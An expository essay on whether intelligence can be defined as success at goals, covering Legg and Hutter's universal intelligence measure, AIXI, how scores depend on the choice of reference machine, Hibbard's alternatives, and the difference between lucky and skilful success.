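# Whether intelligence can be measured by success at goals, and how success at one level of detail relates to success at another

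## Goals, success and the three questions

Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence but have not agreed on one. In one family of definitions, a person, an animal or a machine is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different situations. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known wording of this view, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

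That wording leaves a lot open. For example, a dinner can fail even though the cook makes every dish well. Suppose a host hires a cook to make soup, a roast and a tart for eight guests, and each dish comes out as it should. But the roast reaches the table an hour after the soup, the guest of honour doesn't eat meat, and half the guests go home before the tart is served.

The failed dinner raises three questions. The first is whether success measures intelligence. People talking the evening over could argue about whether the failed dinner counts against the cook's intelligence or the good dishes count in its favour. The second is whether reward and punishment should follow success. The host has to decide whether to pay the cook for the dishes, dock the cook's pay for the evening, or ignore the result and ask how sensibly the cook acted on what the cook knew. The third is whether success at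 one level of detail brings success at another. Someone may wonder how three good dishes could make a bad dinner, and whether a good dinner would have proved that the dishes were good.

A host can answer one of these questions without answering the others. The host can think the cook very clever and still withhold the bonus, because the contract promised a good evening. But the answer about levels affects the other two. If good dishes guaranteed a good dinner, the host could pay by the dish and stop worrying about the evening, and anyone could judge the cook's ability by looking only at the work in the kitchen.

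### The basic terms

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a cook, a dog or a chess program. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, including the rules that decide what follows from its actions. A cook's environment includes the oven, the guests and the fact that meat goes cold. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) allow environments ranging from a large and complex world to a game of tic-tac-toe.

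A goal is a state or outcome that sets the standard for whether an agent's actions succeed or fail. Success is meeting that standard, fully or partly; a dinner that six of the eight guests enjoy is a partial success. Reward and punishment are what the agent receives after acting, such as praise, a fine, a biscuit, or, for a program, a positive or negative number. The level of resolution is how finely one divides an activity when judging its success. For example, a critic can judge cooking by the dish, the evening or the season.

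Of these terms, "goal" causes the most trouble, because people can disagree about whose standard applies. The cook succeeded if the goal was the cook's, to make three good dishes, but not if it was the host's, to have a good evening. The problem is worse with animals, since we can't ask them what their goals are. Legg and Hutter joke that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success. Their joke also illustrates a risk, which is that someone who can choose the goal after the fact can make almost anything look intelligent.

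It is not obvious which things have goals. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees, but it seems odd to say that it is trying to. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on a 2016 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher of that name, summarises one answer, which Sutton took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this account, whether a system has a goal depends on how an observer can best understand it. Someone living in the house does well to think of the thermostat as aiming at a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. Whether a thing has a goal would then depend partly on what the observer needs to know.

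### What intelligence is, and how anyone finds out

A definition of intelligence states what it is, while a test measures how much of it somebody has. The psychologist Edwin Boring treated the two as the same in 1923, when he defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter think this is less facetious than it sounds, since an ability that shows up a little in everything may be easiest to identify through the abstract problems that testers use. The psychologist Sternberg (2005) rejects Boring's definition in *The Theory of Successful Intelligence*, arguing that tests sample part of the range of intellectual skills and that a score is one indicator among many.

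An example in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) favours keeping the questions apart. A child's ability to repeat back a long string of digits correlates with the child's other intellectual abilities, so it is decent evidence of intelligence and a useful test item. Any computer can do it, however limited, so it is worthless as evidence about a machine. It would be strange to conclude that intelligence itself is one thing in children and another in machines. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, compared intelligence to electricity, which we know by the heat and magnetic fields it produces but do not confuse with those effects.

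Someone may hold that intelligence is the ability to succeed, or that it is something else, perhaps good judgment, of which success is a sign, possibly a poor one. Legg and Hutter present their sentence as a definition, though the verb "measures" blurs this distinction a little. Even on their definition, one success or failure is only evidence of intelligence, because an agent can have an ability and still fail on a particular occasion.

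Success also depends on things that nobody counts as intelligence, and writers have worked hardest to separate out knowledge. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, the French psychologist Binet (1905) told examiners to treat each child as if they could not read or write, so that schooling would not affect the result. Binet also described a girl whose memory was far better than the researchers' own, but whom they classed as severely deficient in intelligence. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is intelligent because it contains a great deal of knowledge. They require that an agent be able to use what it knows for some purpose.

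Learning makes this harder, because it is how agents acquire knowledge. A child picks up new skills fast but makes mistakes that no adult would make, so it is unclear which of the two is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter treat this as a question of time scale. An agent that solves a hard problem at once is usually drawing on experience, and one that solves it eventually by trying everything may need very little intelligence, so they look for learning that is as quick as the problem allows. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) still faults their definition for stressing ability over adaptability. It argues that a definition based on learning has an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while one based on performance requires an ever-growing list of benchmarks. The point about testing has merit, but the criticism seems too harsh as a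 reading of Legg and Hutter, since they say that the capacity to learn is implicit in coping with a wide range of environments.

Power, meaning the resources available to an agent, also brings success. A cook with six assistants and a second oven would have served the roast on time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, adds a correction for this to Legg and Hutter's definition in *What is Intelligence?*. If two agents are equally able to bring about what they prefer, but one needs far more resources, the one that needs fewer seems more intelligent. MIRI therefore proposes dividing what an agent can achieve by the resources it uses, and admits that the result is still imprecise.

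Finally, rationality is choosing well given what one believes and wants. If the host had told the cook that everyone ate meat, the roast was a rational choice that failed. A cook who knew about the guest's diet and made the roast anyway out of stubbornness may be highly intelligent but was not being rational. Sternberg devotes part of the 2005 article to people like this, who are both intelligent and foolish.

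### Where the success view comes from

Binet devised thirty short tasks of increasing difficulty to help decide which children belonged in the classes Paris was about to open for those who could not keep up in ordinary schools. Binet wanted the tasks to bring out judgment, which he placed at the centre of intelligence and also described as good sense, initiative and "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". Wechsler later wrote of a global capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Both psychologists described the intelligent person as someone who copes well with the surroundings, but they also treated intelligence as a faculty or capacity inside the person, so people on either side of the later dispute can claim them as predecessors.

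Sternberg's 2005 article makes success central by defining "successful intelligence" as the ability to achieve one's goals in life within one's sociocultural context. People do this by making the most of their strengths and making up for their weaknesses, and they may adapt to their environment, reshape it or leave it for another. A future Supreme Court judge and a future novelist need different things, so intelligence means something a little different for each. Sternberg adds that an evaluation should ask whether the person has chosen a worthwhile set of goals as well as whether they have the skills to reach them. *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) widened the definition to formulating goals, striving for them and achieving them "to the extent possible", so that people are not marked down for failing at something nobody in their position could have done.

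McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The words "computational part" exclude advantages such as physical strength, good tools and family wealth, and keep whatever the agent contributes by working out what to do. McCarthy acknowledged that the definition was unfinished, because researchers could not yet say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent.

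Legg and Hutter based their definition of intelligence on existing ones. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy, and *Universal Intelligence* discusses ten from psychology, including Binet's, Wechsler's and Sternberg's. They find that the definitions share three features. First, intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with something outside itself, which they call the environment. Second, it involves succeeding or profiting, which implies an objective. Third, the stress on learning and adapting implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance, so the ability must extend over a range of possible situations. These features supply the three elements of their definition, which are an agent, goals and a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter then turned the definition into a formal measure, an average of success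 across many environments.

It is doubtful how well the definition sums up the field. Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions because they thought these took a similar perspective, so the agreement among them partly reflects that choice. The larger collection is more mixed. The word "goal" appears in nine of its eighteen definitions by AI researchers, in two of the thirty-five by psychologists, and in none of the eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups. Psychologists mostly write about adapting, learning and solving problems. Legg and Hutter inferred from this that intelligence involves goals. The inference is reasonable, since it is hard to see what adapting well could mean without some standard of doing well, but not all psychologists made it.

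Requiring a wide range keeps the definition from rewarding an agent that can do only one thing well. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses the philosopher David Gamez's proposal that, for AI systems, accurate prediction and the ability to achieve goals are the same thing. The paper accepts this for a program built to do a single job, where the prediction is the job. It leaves the question open for an agent that has many different goals or sets new ones for itself.

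In one of the collected definitions, the engineer James Albus called a system intelligent if it acts appropriately in an uncertain environment, meaning in a way that makes success more probable. He defined success as achieving subgoals "that support the system's ultimate goal", so the relation between levels is part of the definition. The cook's perfect roast therefore counts as a success only if it helped make the dinner a success, which is doubtful if the guest of honour eats no meat.

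### Intelligence as a set of mental capacities

The main alternative defines intelligence by what goes on in the mind, regardless of the results. During the public dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and social class, the *Wall Street Journal* published *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement signed by 52 professors. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly and from experience.

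On this view, intelligence makes success more likely. According to the statement, a high IQ does not guarantee success, nor does a low one guarantee failure. Personality, special talents, physical abilities and experience also matter, and intelligence gives a bigger advantage in novel, changing or ambiguous settings than in routine ones. A single failure, such as one spoiled dinner, would therefore be weak evidence about the cook's intelligence.

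The signatures are some evidence of agreement among researchers. Gottfredson invited 131 researchers and heard back from 100 before the deadline. Of the 48 who declined, only seven did so because they thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, and four disputed its conception of intelligence. But the researchers were responding to 25 claims at once, many of them about group differences and heredity, and nobody asked them to choose between defining intelligence by capacities and defining it by success.

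Legg and Hutter see no conflict with the 52. They reply that reasoning, planning and the other listed abilities let people achieve their goals, and that anyone who lacked one of them would cope with fewer environments. But they leave the list out of their definition, because the capacities an agent needs depend on its tasks, and a machine might succeed by using capacities that humans do not have. So they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones they turn out to be.

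That is a good answer to anyone with a closed list of abilities, but Gottfredson's list is open ("among other things"). The remaining dispute is whether a capacity counts as intelligence when nothing directs it at a goal. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but point out that its intelligence would be unobservable and make no practical difference. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) instead sets out to measure the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying the goals.

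The two views will probably agree in most actual cases. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, and argues that an agent with four properties would satisfy all five: motivation, the ability to predict what its actions will lead to, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. The last three are capacities in Gottfredson's sense, but motivation is closer to having a goal. If the cook still understood kitchens and guests perfectly but had no motivation, and so did not care how the evening went, the cook would be as intelligent as before on the capacity view. A defender of the success view would have to decide whether the ability to achieve goals includes the will to pursue them.

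## Intelligence as average success across many environments

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence about achieving goals into a formula that gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1, which they call universal intelligence. In principle, a tester would put the agent into every environment that a computer could simulate, record how much reward it earned in each, and add up the results, giving simpler environments more weight. Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly, but the formula is still worth studying because it specifies how to compare early success with late success and how much each environment should count, which the English sentence leaves open.

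### One agent in one environment

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The observation is whatever the agent can perceive, and the reward is a number from 0 to 1, so this version has no punishments. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives its action (or the probability of each action) for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after every history.

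Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round someone tosses both coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money won is the reward. If the coins are fair, the chance of one head is a half, and the chances of no heads and two heads are a quarter each. A player who always guesses 1 therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, twice as much as a player who always guesses 2.

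But the coins may be biased. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, two heads is the most likely result, and the player should switch to guessing 2. A player who keeps count will eventually notice this and do better than one who keeps guessing 1 out of habit. So learning helps when the player doesn't know which coins are in use.

Legg and Hutter use rewards because the agent needs a way to learn its goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then the agent would have only that one goal. Explaining the goal would require the agent to understand language, and even a dog understands little of it. With rewards, the agent always seeks reward, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. The goal is therefore part of the environment, so two games with the same rules but different rewards count as two environments.

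### Adding up success over time

Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. A second agent earns 0.2 per cycle while it explores for 80 cycles, then 1.0 per cycle after that. After 100 cycles, the quick agent has 90 and the explorer has 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 1.0 = 36. After 1,000 cycles, the quick agent has 900 and the explorer has 16 + 920 = 936. The explorer is 56 behind when it stops exploring and then gains 0.1 per cycle on the quick agent, so the two are level at cycle 640, with 576 each.

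Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. The usual method is to discount each reward, multiplying it by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every cycle of delay. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten cycles away counts as about 0.42, and one a hundred cycles away counts as about 0.004. An agent with this discount rate looks roughly 20 cycles ahead, so the quick agent wins easily. The explorer wins only if γ is above about 0.998, which means looking roughly 600 cycles ahead.

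Legg and Hutter rejected discounting at a fixed rate, because for any such rate there is a task that requires looking further ahead. A horizon of five cycles is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and discounting would give them a different one for each value of γ. They considered a discount under which agents look further ahead as they get older, as people seem to do, but settled on something simpler. They admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The value V of a policy π in an environment μ is then just the total reward the agent can expect:

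V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. E is the expected value, the average over all chance outcomes. The formula has no discount rate.

Because of the bound on total reward, how much early rewards count relative to late ones is part of each environment. The two-coins game doesn't qualify as described, because a player could keep winning dollars forever. It would qualify if, for example, a correct guess paid 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Always guessing 1 would then have a value of 1/2 if the coins are fair. But half of the prize money would depend on the first guess, which the player makes before seeing any tosses. If the prizes shrank more slowly, players would have more time to learn, but the game would be a different environment.

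Likewise, the quick learner does better than the explorer when prizes shrink fast, but not when they shrink slowly. Universal intelligence includes environments with both reward schedules and with every other schedule a computer could follow, so the result depends on how much weight each one gets. Legg and Hutter also concede that the bound looks strange if the environment is the whole universe, which doesn't give anyone rewards. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they make it part of the environment for simplicity.

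### Weighting the environments

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When a test asks people to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents gain, on average, from expecting simple patterns.

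Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short loop can print them, but a trillion random digits almost certainly have a very high K because the program has to contain more or less the whole string. Similarly, an environment has a low K if a short program can describe it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which they call the reference machine. It must be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

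Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its values in all the environments, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1. The weights also add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1.

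A complex environment can be easy to succeed in. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with very intricate behaviour that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, describe an environment where all the complexity appears only after one particular sequence of actions. Most agents will never perform that sequence, so the environment looks simple to them. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor concerns how the world works rather than how hard it is to earn rewards there.

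They check the formula by asking how it would rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low, because it can only play chess. It ranks below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought the highest rewards after each observation. That program fails in a game that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because it doesn't take its own last action into account. A version with a longer memory does better.

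Planning also helps. In another of their games, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times what resting would give in that cycle. A program that considers only the next reward usually stays at the bottom, while one that considers the next two rewards will climb. These rankings are plausible, though Legg and Hutter argue for them informally and do not calculate any scores.

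AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and weights each one by its simplicity and how well it fits what has happened so far. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general.

### How much depends on the weights

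The choice of weights can determine which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in each of the others, while agent B earns 0.3 in the first and 0.9 in each of the others. A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.15 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.4875, so A counts as more intelligent. If the weights are reversed and the agents behave exactly as before, A's score falls to 0.2625 and B's rises to 0.7125, so B counts as more intelligent.

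The real weights are just as uneven. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 of the simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for the infinitely many others. They add that many simple environments are useless for comparing agents, because the rewards are the same whatever the agent does. So although the definition covers a wide range of environments, a handful of very simple ones may largely determine the score.

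Which environments are simple depends on the reference machine. An environment that has a short program on one machine may need a long one on another. But any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator. For this reason, most theorists treat the choice of machine as unimportant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the custom is to prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

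The ranking of agents can depend on the choice of machine. An environment's weight halves with each bit added to K, so a translator of only 20 bits could make the weight about a million times larger or smaller. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change which of two agents is more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

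Without some such restriction, the effect has no limit, as Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. For any environment, such as a game of tic-tac-toe, one can build a machine that runs it when given the one-digit program "1", and runs every other environment only if the program starts with a long string of zeros. The machine is still universal, since it can run everything. But tic-tac-toe now has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have almost none. An agent's universal intelligence on this machine is therefore half its success at tic-tac-toe, plus a negligible amount from the other environments.

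Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further and showed that a suitable machine can reverse the ranking. They imagine an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell", where it is 0 forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either more than 0.999 or less than 0.001. To give AIXI a low score, one only has to find out its first action and make that action lead to hell. Increasing the environment's weight then brings AIXI's score as close to 0 as one likes, while agents that start differently score close to 1.

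In another theorem, Leike and Hutter keep the measure unchanged and construct a version of AIXI that behaves badly. They take any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to this policy but gives 0 reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then construct a machine that gives this environment a very large weight. An AIXI that uses this machine will do nothing as long as it expects even a small reward from doing nothing, because it calculates that any other action would probably end all future reward. Leike and Hutter call these weights a dogmatic prior, comparing the agent to a believer who keeps to an arbitrary ideology for fear of hell.

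The AIXI with the dogmatic prior never discovers that the threat is false, because as long as it does nothing, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world. If the policy is bad enough, this AIXI's score on an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, but on the dogmatic machine the policy scores very close to the highest possible. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, therefore counts as almost perfectly intelligent on some universal machine.

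A program that only makes predictions doesn't have this problem. Odd starting assumptions cause it to make extra mistakes, but only up to a fixed limit, because it gets feedback on every prediction and corrects itself. An agent gets feedback only on the actions it takes, so a false belief about other actions can last forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

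These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic one unnatural. The theorems still show that not every universal machine will do, so anyone who uses the measure has to defend a particular choice. The theorems do not prove that two reasonable machines would give very different results for real agents.

### Why equal weights fail

Giving every environment the same weight, which might seem fairer, is possible only if the number of environments is finite. Hibbard studied this case for environments that have a fixed number of internal states and never return to an earlier state during the test. If all such environments count equally, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready had proved for search methods.

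A game with two buttons, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1, illustrates why. There are four possible games: neither button gives 1, only the left does, only the right does, or both do. Each button gives 1 in two of the four games, so every player averages 1/2 across them. The average is still 1/2 in a second round with new buttons, because whatever happened in the first round, each new button gives 1 in half of the possible games. Hibbard's proof similarly pairs every environment that gives a reward of 1 at some point with one that gives 0 at that point and is otherwise identical. The agent cannot tell which of the two it is in until it has acted.

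Under equal weights, experience does not help an agent, because past observations give no information about future ones. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, which does not use equal weights. They are right, but this means that intelligence can help an agent only if the weights favour environments with some kind of order.

Dropping the weights works no better. A definition without them could count one agent as more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent meets this standard against any other. For either of two agents, there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the other from the point where they first act differently.

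The remaining question is whether simplicity is the right basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The no-free-lunch result partly supports this criticism, because it shows that some assumption about the world is necessary, but not that the assumption has to be simplicity.

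### Looking for a natural machine

One reply is to find a machine so natural that nobody could reasonably object to it. According to Leike and Hutter, Markus Müller attempted this by looking for a stable set of probabilities over universal machines, based on how easily each machine can simulate the others. He found that no such set exists.

Another idea is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and some ordinary machine. This excludes the most extreme cases, but someone still has to choose the ordinary machine. It may also exclude too few machines. According to Leike and Hutter's calculations, ten extra bits are enough to run ordinary programs on a dogmatic machine that makes the agent follow a given policy whenever it expects a reward of more than about 0.001. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing"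 has a short description.

Averaging over all the machines does not help either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proves that a mixture of the weightings from all universal machines is another weighting of the same kind. The theorem is about predicting sequences, but agents face a similar difficulty, because someone has to choose how much weight each machine gets in the average.

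In practice, theorists often pick a machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, assumes a fixed reference machine. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) offers some guidance on which one to pick. It finds that a different definition of intelligence, by the AI researcher François Chollet, which also uses program length, depends heavily on the programming language because of the supposedly harmless constant. It suggests fixing a language with as little built-in information as possible. This would rule out machines designed to favour one environment, and researchers who agreed on a language would be measuring the same thing. But two languages with equally little built-in information could still rank A and B differently, and the theory provides no way to decide which ranking is right.

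### Accepting the dependence

The dependence on weights may not be a fault. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, whose own measure depends on a choice of domain, holds that such dependence is appropriate because intelligence is always relative to some domain. If so, the weights specify the domain of interest. For example, a host who wants to hire a cook can give kitchens most of the weight.

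Hibbard argued in 2008 that the weights should reflect the physical world in some abstract way, because our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in that world. He proposed describing environments by programs in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers. Similar actions would then usually have similar results, as they do in physics, and agents could learn from similar cases. Hibbard also set a minimum and a maximum length for the programs. The minimum prevents a few environments with very short programs from dominating the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that it is unclear where to set the minimum, and that a test without simple environments cannot measure agents of low intelligence.

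Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, discuss how the choice of machine would affect which environments the measure favours. A machine based on Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists. One based on Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure. A very elaborate machine could resemble the real world, so that each challenge had about the same weight in the test as it has in life. Such a machine would be the most useful for judging agents that have to work in the real world, but also by far the hardest to build.

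This is probably the best defence of the measure, because it gives a reason for the weights. Doing nothing is not an intelligent policy, since our world rarely punishes every other action forever. But Legg and Hutter saw it as an advantage that the measure does not depend on subjective criteria and is in no way centred on humans. If the weights reflect our world, or somebody's purposes within it, the measure loses some of both advantages and becomes less universal.

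### A ladder instead of an average

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* later proposed a measure that involves no averaging. Hibbard objected that universal intelligence gives easy environments more weight than hard ones and counts rewards from the first cycle, before the agent has had time to learn. People do not judge one another's intelligence that way.

His alternative is a guessing game. In each round an opponent, called an evader, produces a 0 or a 1, and the agent tries to predict it. The evader can react to the agent's earlier guesses. The agent passes if it is always right from some round onwards. Hibbard sorts evaders into levels by their number of internal states, which limits how much they can remember. An agent's intelligence is the highest number m such that it passes against every evader with at most m states. A second number, t, is the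 round by which the agent has stopped making mistakes. If two agents are at the same level, the faster learner ranks higher.

The lowest level has only four evaders: one always produces 0, one always produces 1, one repeats the agent's last guess, and one produces the opposite of that guess. An agent that always guesses 0 passes against the first and third but fails against the others, so its score is 0. A better agent can list all the evaders it might be facing, cross off those that don't fit what has happened, and guess what the first remaining one would produce. Hibbard proves that this method works at every level, and that every agent with a finite memory fails at some level.

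The ladder solves both problems that Hibbard set out to solve and does not need a weight for each environment, but it has drawbacks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe complained that under universal intelligence, a genius who is not very good at simple things would score badly. Hibbard's scale is even harsher, because an agent that fails against any of the four simplest evaders scores 0, however well it does against the rest. The measure also covers only the prediction of opponents that never act at random, which is a small part of achieving goals. And someone still has to decide what makes one evader harder than another. Hibbard counts internal states in one version and computing time in another, and the two may rank evaders differently.

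### Measuring it in practice

Legg and Veness examined whether the choice of machine causes trouble in an actual test. They took BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. They generated programs at random and used each as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the environments have roughly the right weights without anyone having to compute K. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

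They had to compromise in several places. They discarded programs that took too long to run, never read the agent's actions, or never produced any output. They also dropped the rule that total reward cannot exceed 1, because there is no way to tell whether a random program obeys it. Instead, they ran each trial for a fixed number of cycles and counted all rewards equally. They ran each program both as it was and with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

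The test compared six kinds of agent. The simplest acted at random, and the next simplest only tracked the average reward from each action. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning which action is best in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a rough approximation of AIXI that can run on a computer. Legg and Veness ran each agent on 10,000 sampled programs, except for MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order they had expected, with MC-AIXI at the top. MC-AIXI's score also rose when they let it plan more thoroughly.

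In shorter trials MC-AIXI ranked lower, while the other agents kept their order. Legg and Veness think this is because it builds a more complex model of its environment, which takes longer to learn but is more useful in the end. As with the two learners, the ranking depends on how much later success counts, which is determined here by the length of the trial instead of the discount rate.

Small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols or a different order of outputs, made no real difference to the results, which suggests that the ranking does not depend on small details of the language. But these were all variations on a single machine, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they had only one data point. The agents were also easy to rank in advance, as several of them were improved versions of others. The experiment provides less evidence about difficult cases like A and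 B, where each agent is better than the other at something.

Others choose the tasks themselves instead of sampling them at random. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of AI, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula, calls it practically uncomputable, and replaces it with a finite list of tasks weighted by difficulty. Anyone can calculate this score, but whether A or B comes out as more intelligent depends on which tasks are on the list and how they are weighted.

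## Success by luck and success by ability

One reason to average over many environments is that a single result may be due to luck. Intelligence belongs to the agent, a point Legg and Hutter found to be common to the definitions, but whether an action succeeds can depend on things the agent neither controls nor knows about. The same agent can therefore succeed one day and fail the next without becoming less intelligent, and a dull agent can succeed where a clever one fails, so a single success does not establish intelligence.

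This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a success can be evidence of ability without proving it. Suppose good cooks' dinners succeed 80% of the time and bad cooks' dinners 40%. If a host thinks a new cook is equally likely to be good or bad, then after one successful dinner the host should think the cook is twice as likely to be good as bad. After five successes in a row, the odds are 32 to 1 that the cook is good, provided that luck on one evening doesn't affect the next. A success is also stronger evidence when it is harder to achieve by luck. Anybody can call a coin toss correctly, but a person who opens a safe with a six-digit code on the first attempt almost certainly wasn't guessing.

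### The ten-dollar notes

Legg and Hutter use a game to illustrate the problem. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If the player says yes, the questioner hands over the note. If the player says no, the questioner keeps it. Then they go on to the next note. An intelligent player may try both answers a few times, but will have settled on yes well before round 13. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the connection between the answers and the money may happen to say no in round 13 and survive.

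Legg and Hutter hold that "yes" was still the most intelligent answer, given what the player knew, although it was not the most successful one. In their view, an intelligent agent need not succeed in every situation, but it has to choose the actions one would expect to be most likely to succeed.

This reply judges the player by the choice and ignores the result, but it is consistent with the success view once rewards are averaged over different games. Their formula counts only rewards, and the dim survivor does earn more in the game with the gun. Let each note be worth 1/20, so the whole table is worth 1. In an ordinary game without a gun, a player who always says yes earns 1, and a player who says no only in round 13 earns 0.95. In the game with the gun, the first player earns 0.6 and the second still earns 0.95. Always saying yes therefore earns 0.05 more in the ordinary game and 0.35 less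 in the other, so it is the better policy if the ordinary game has more than seven times the weight. It almost certainly does, because a program for the game with the gun needs an exception for round 13, and just three extra bits divide the weight by eight.

This calculation treats death as the loss of eight notes. If survival were worth much more than $80, even a very small chance of being shot for saying *yes* might be a reason to say *no*. But in other games, about equally complicated, the questioner shoots anyone who says *no* in round 13. The player has no reason to fear one threat more than the other, so they roughly cancel, and *yes* is still the better answer.

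Whether an action is likely to succeed also depends on who is judging. An onlooker who has seen the gun expects "no" to be the better answer. Legg and Hutter base the expectation on the player's own experience and, where that is not enough, on good general assumptions such as Occam's razor. Judging the player therefore requires comparing the actual game with the other games the player could have been in, given what the player knew.

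### Sosa's archer

In the notes game, the clever player chooses well but fails. A person can also act well and succeed without the success being due to ability. The philosopher Ernest Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, explains this with an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. Suppose an archer shoots skilfully, but a gust of wind pushes the arrow off course and a second gust pushes it back, so that it hits the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because it would have missed without the second gust.

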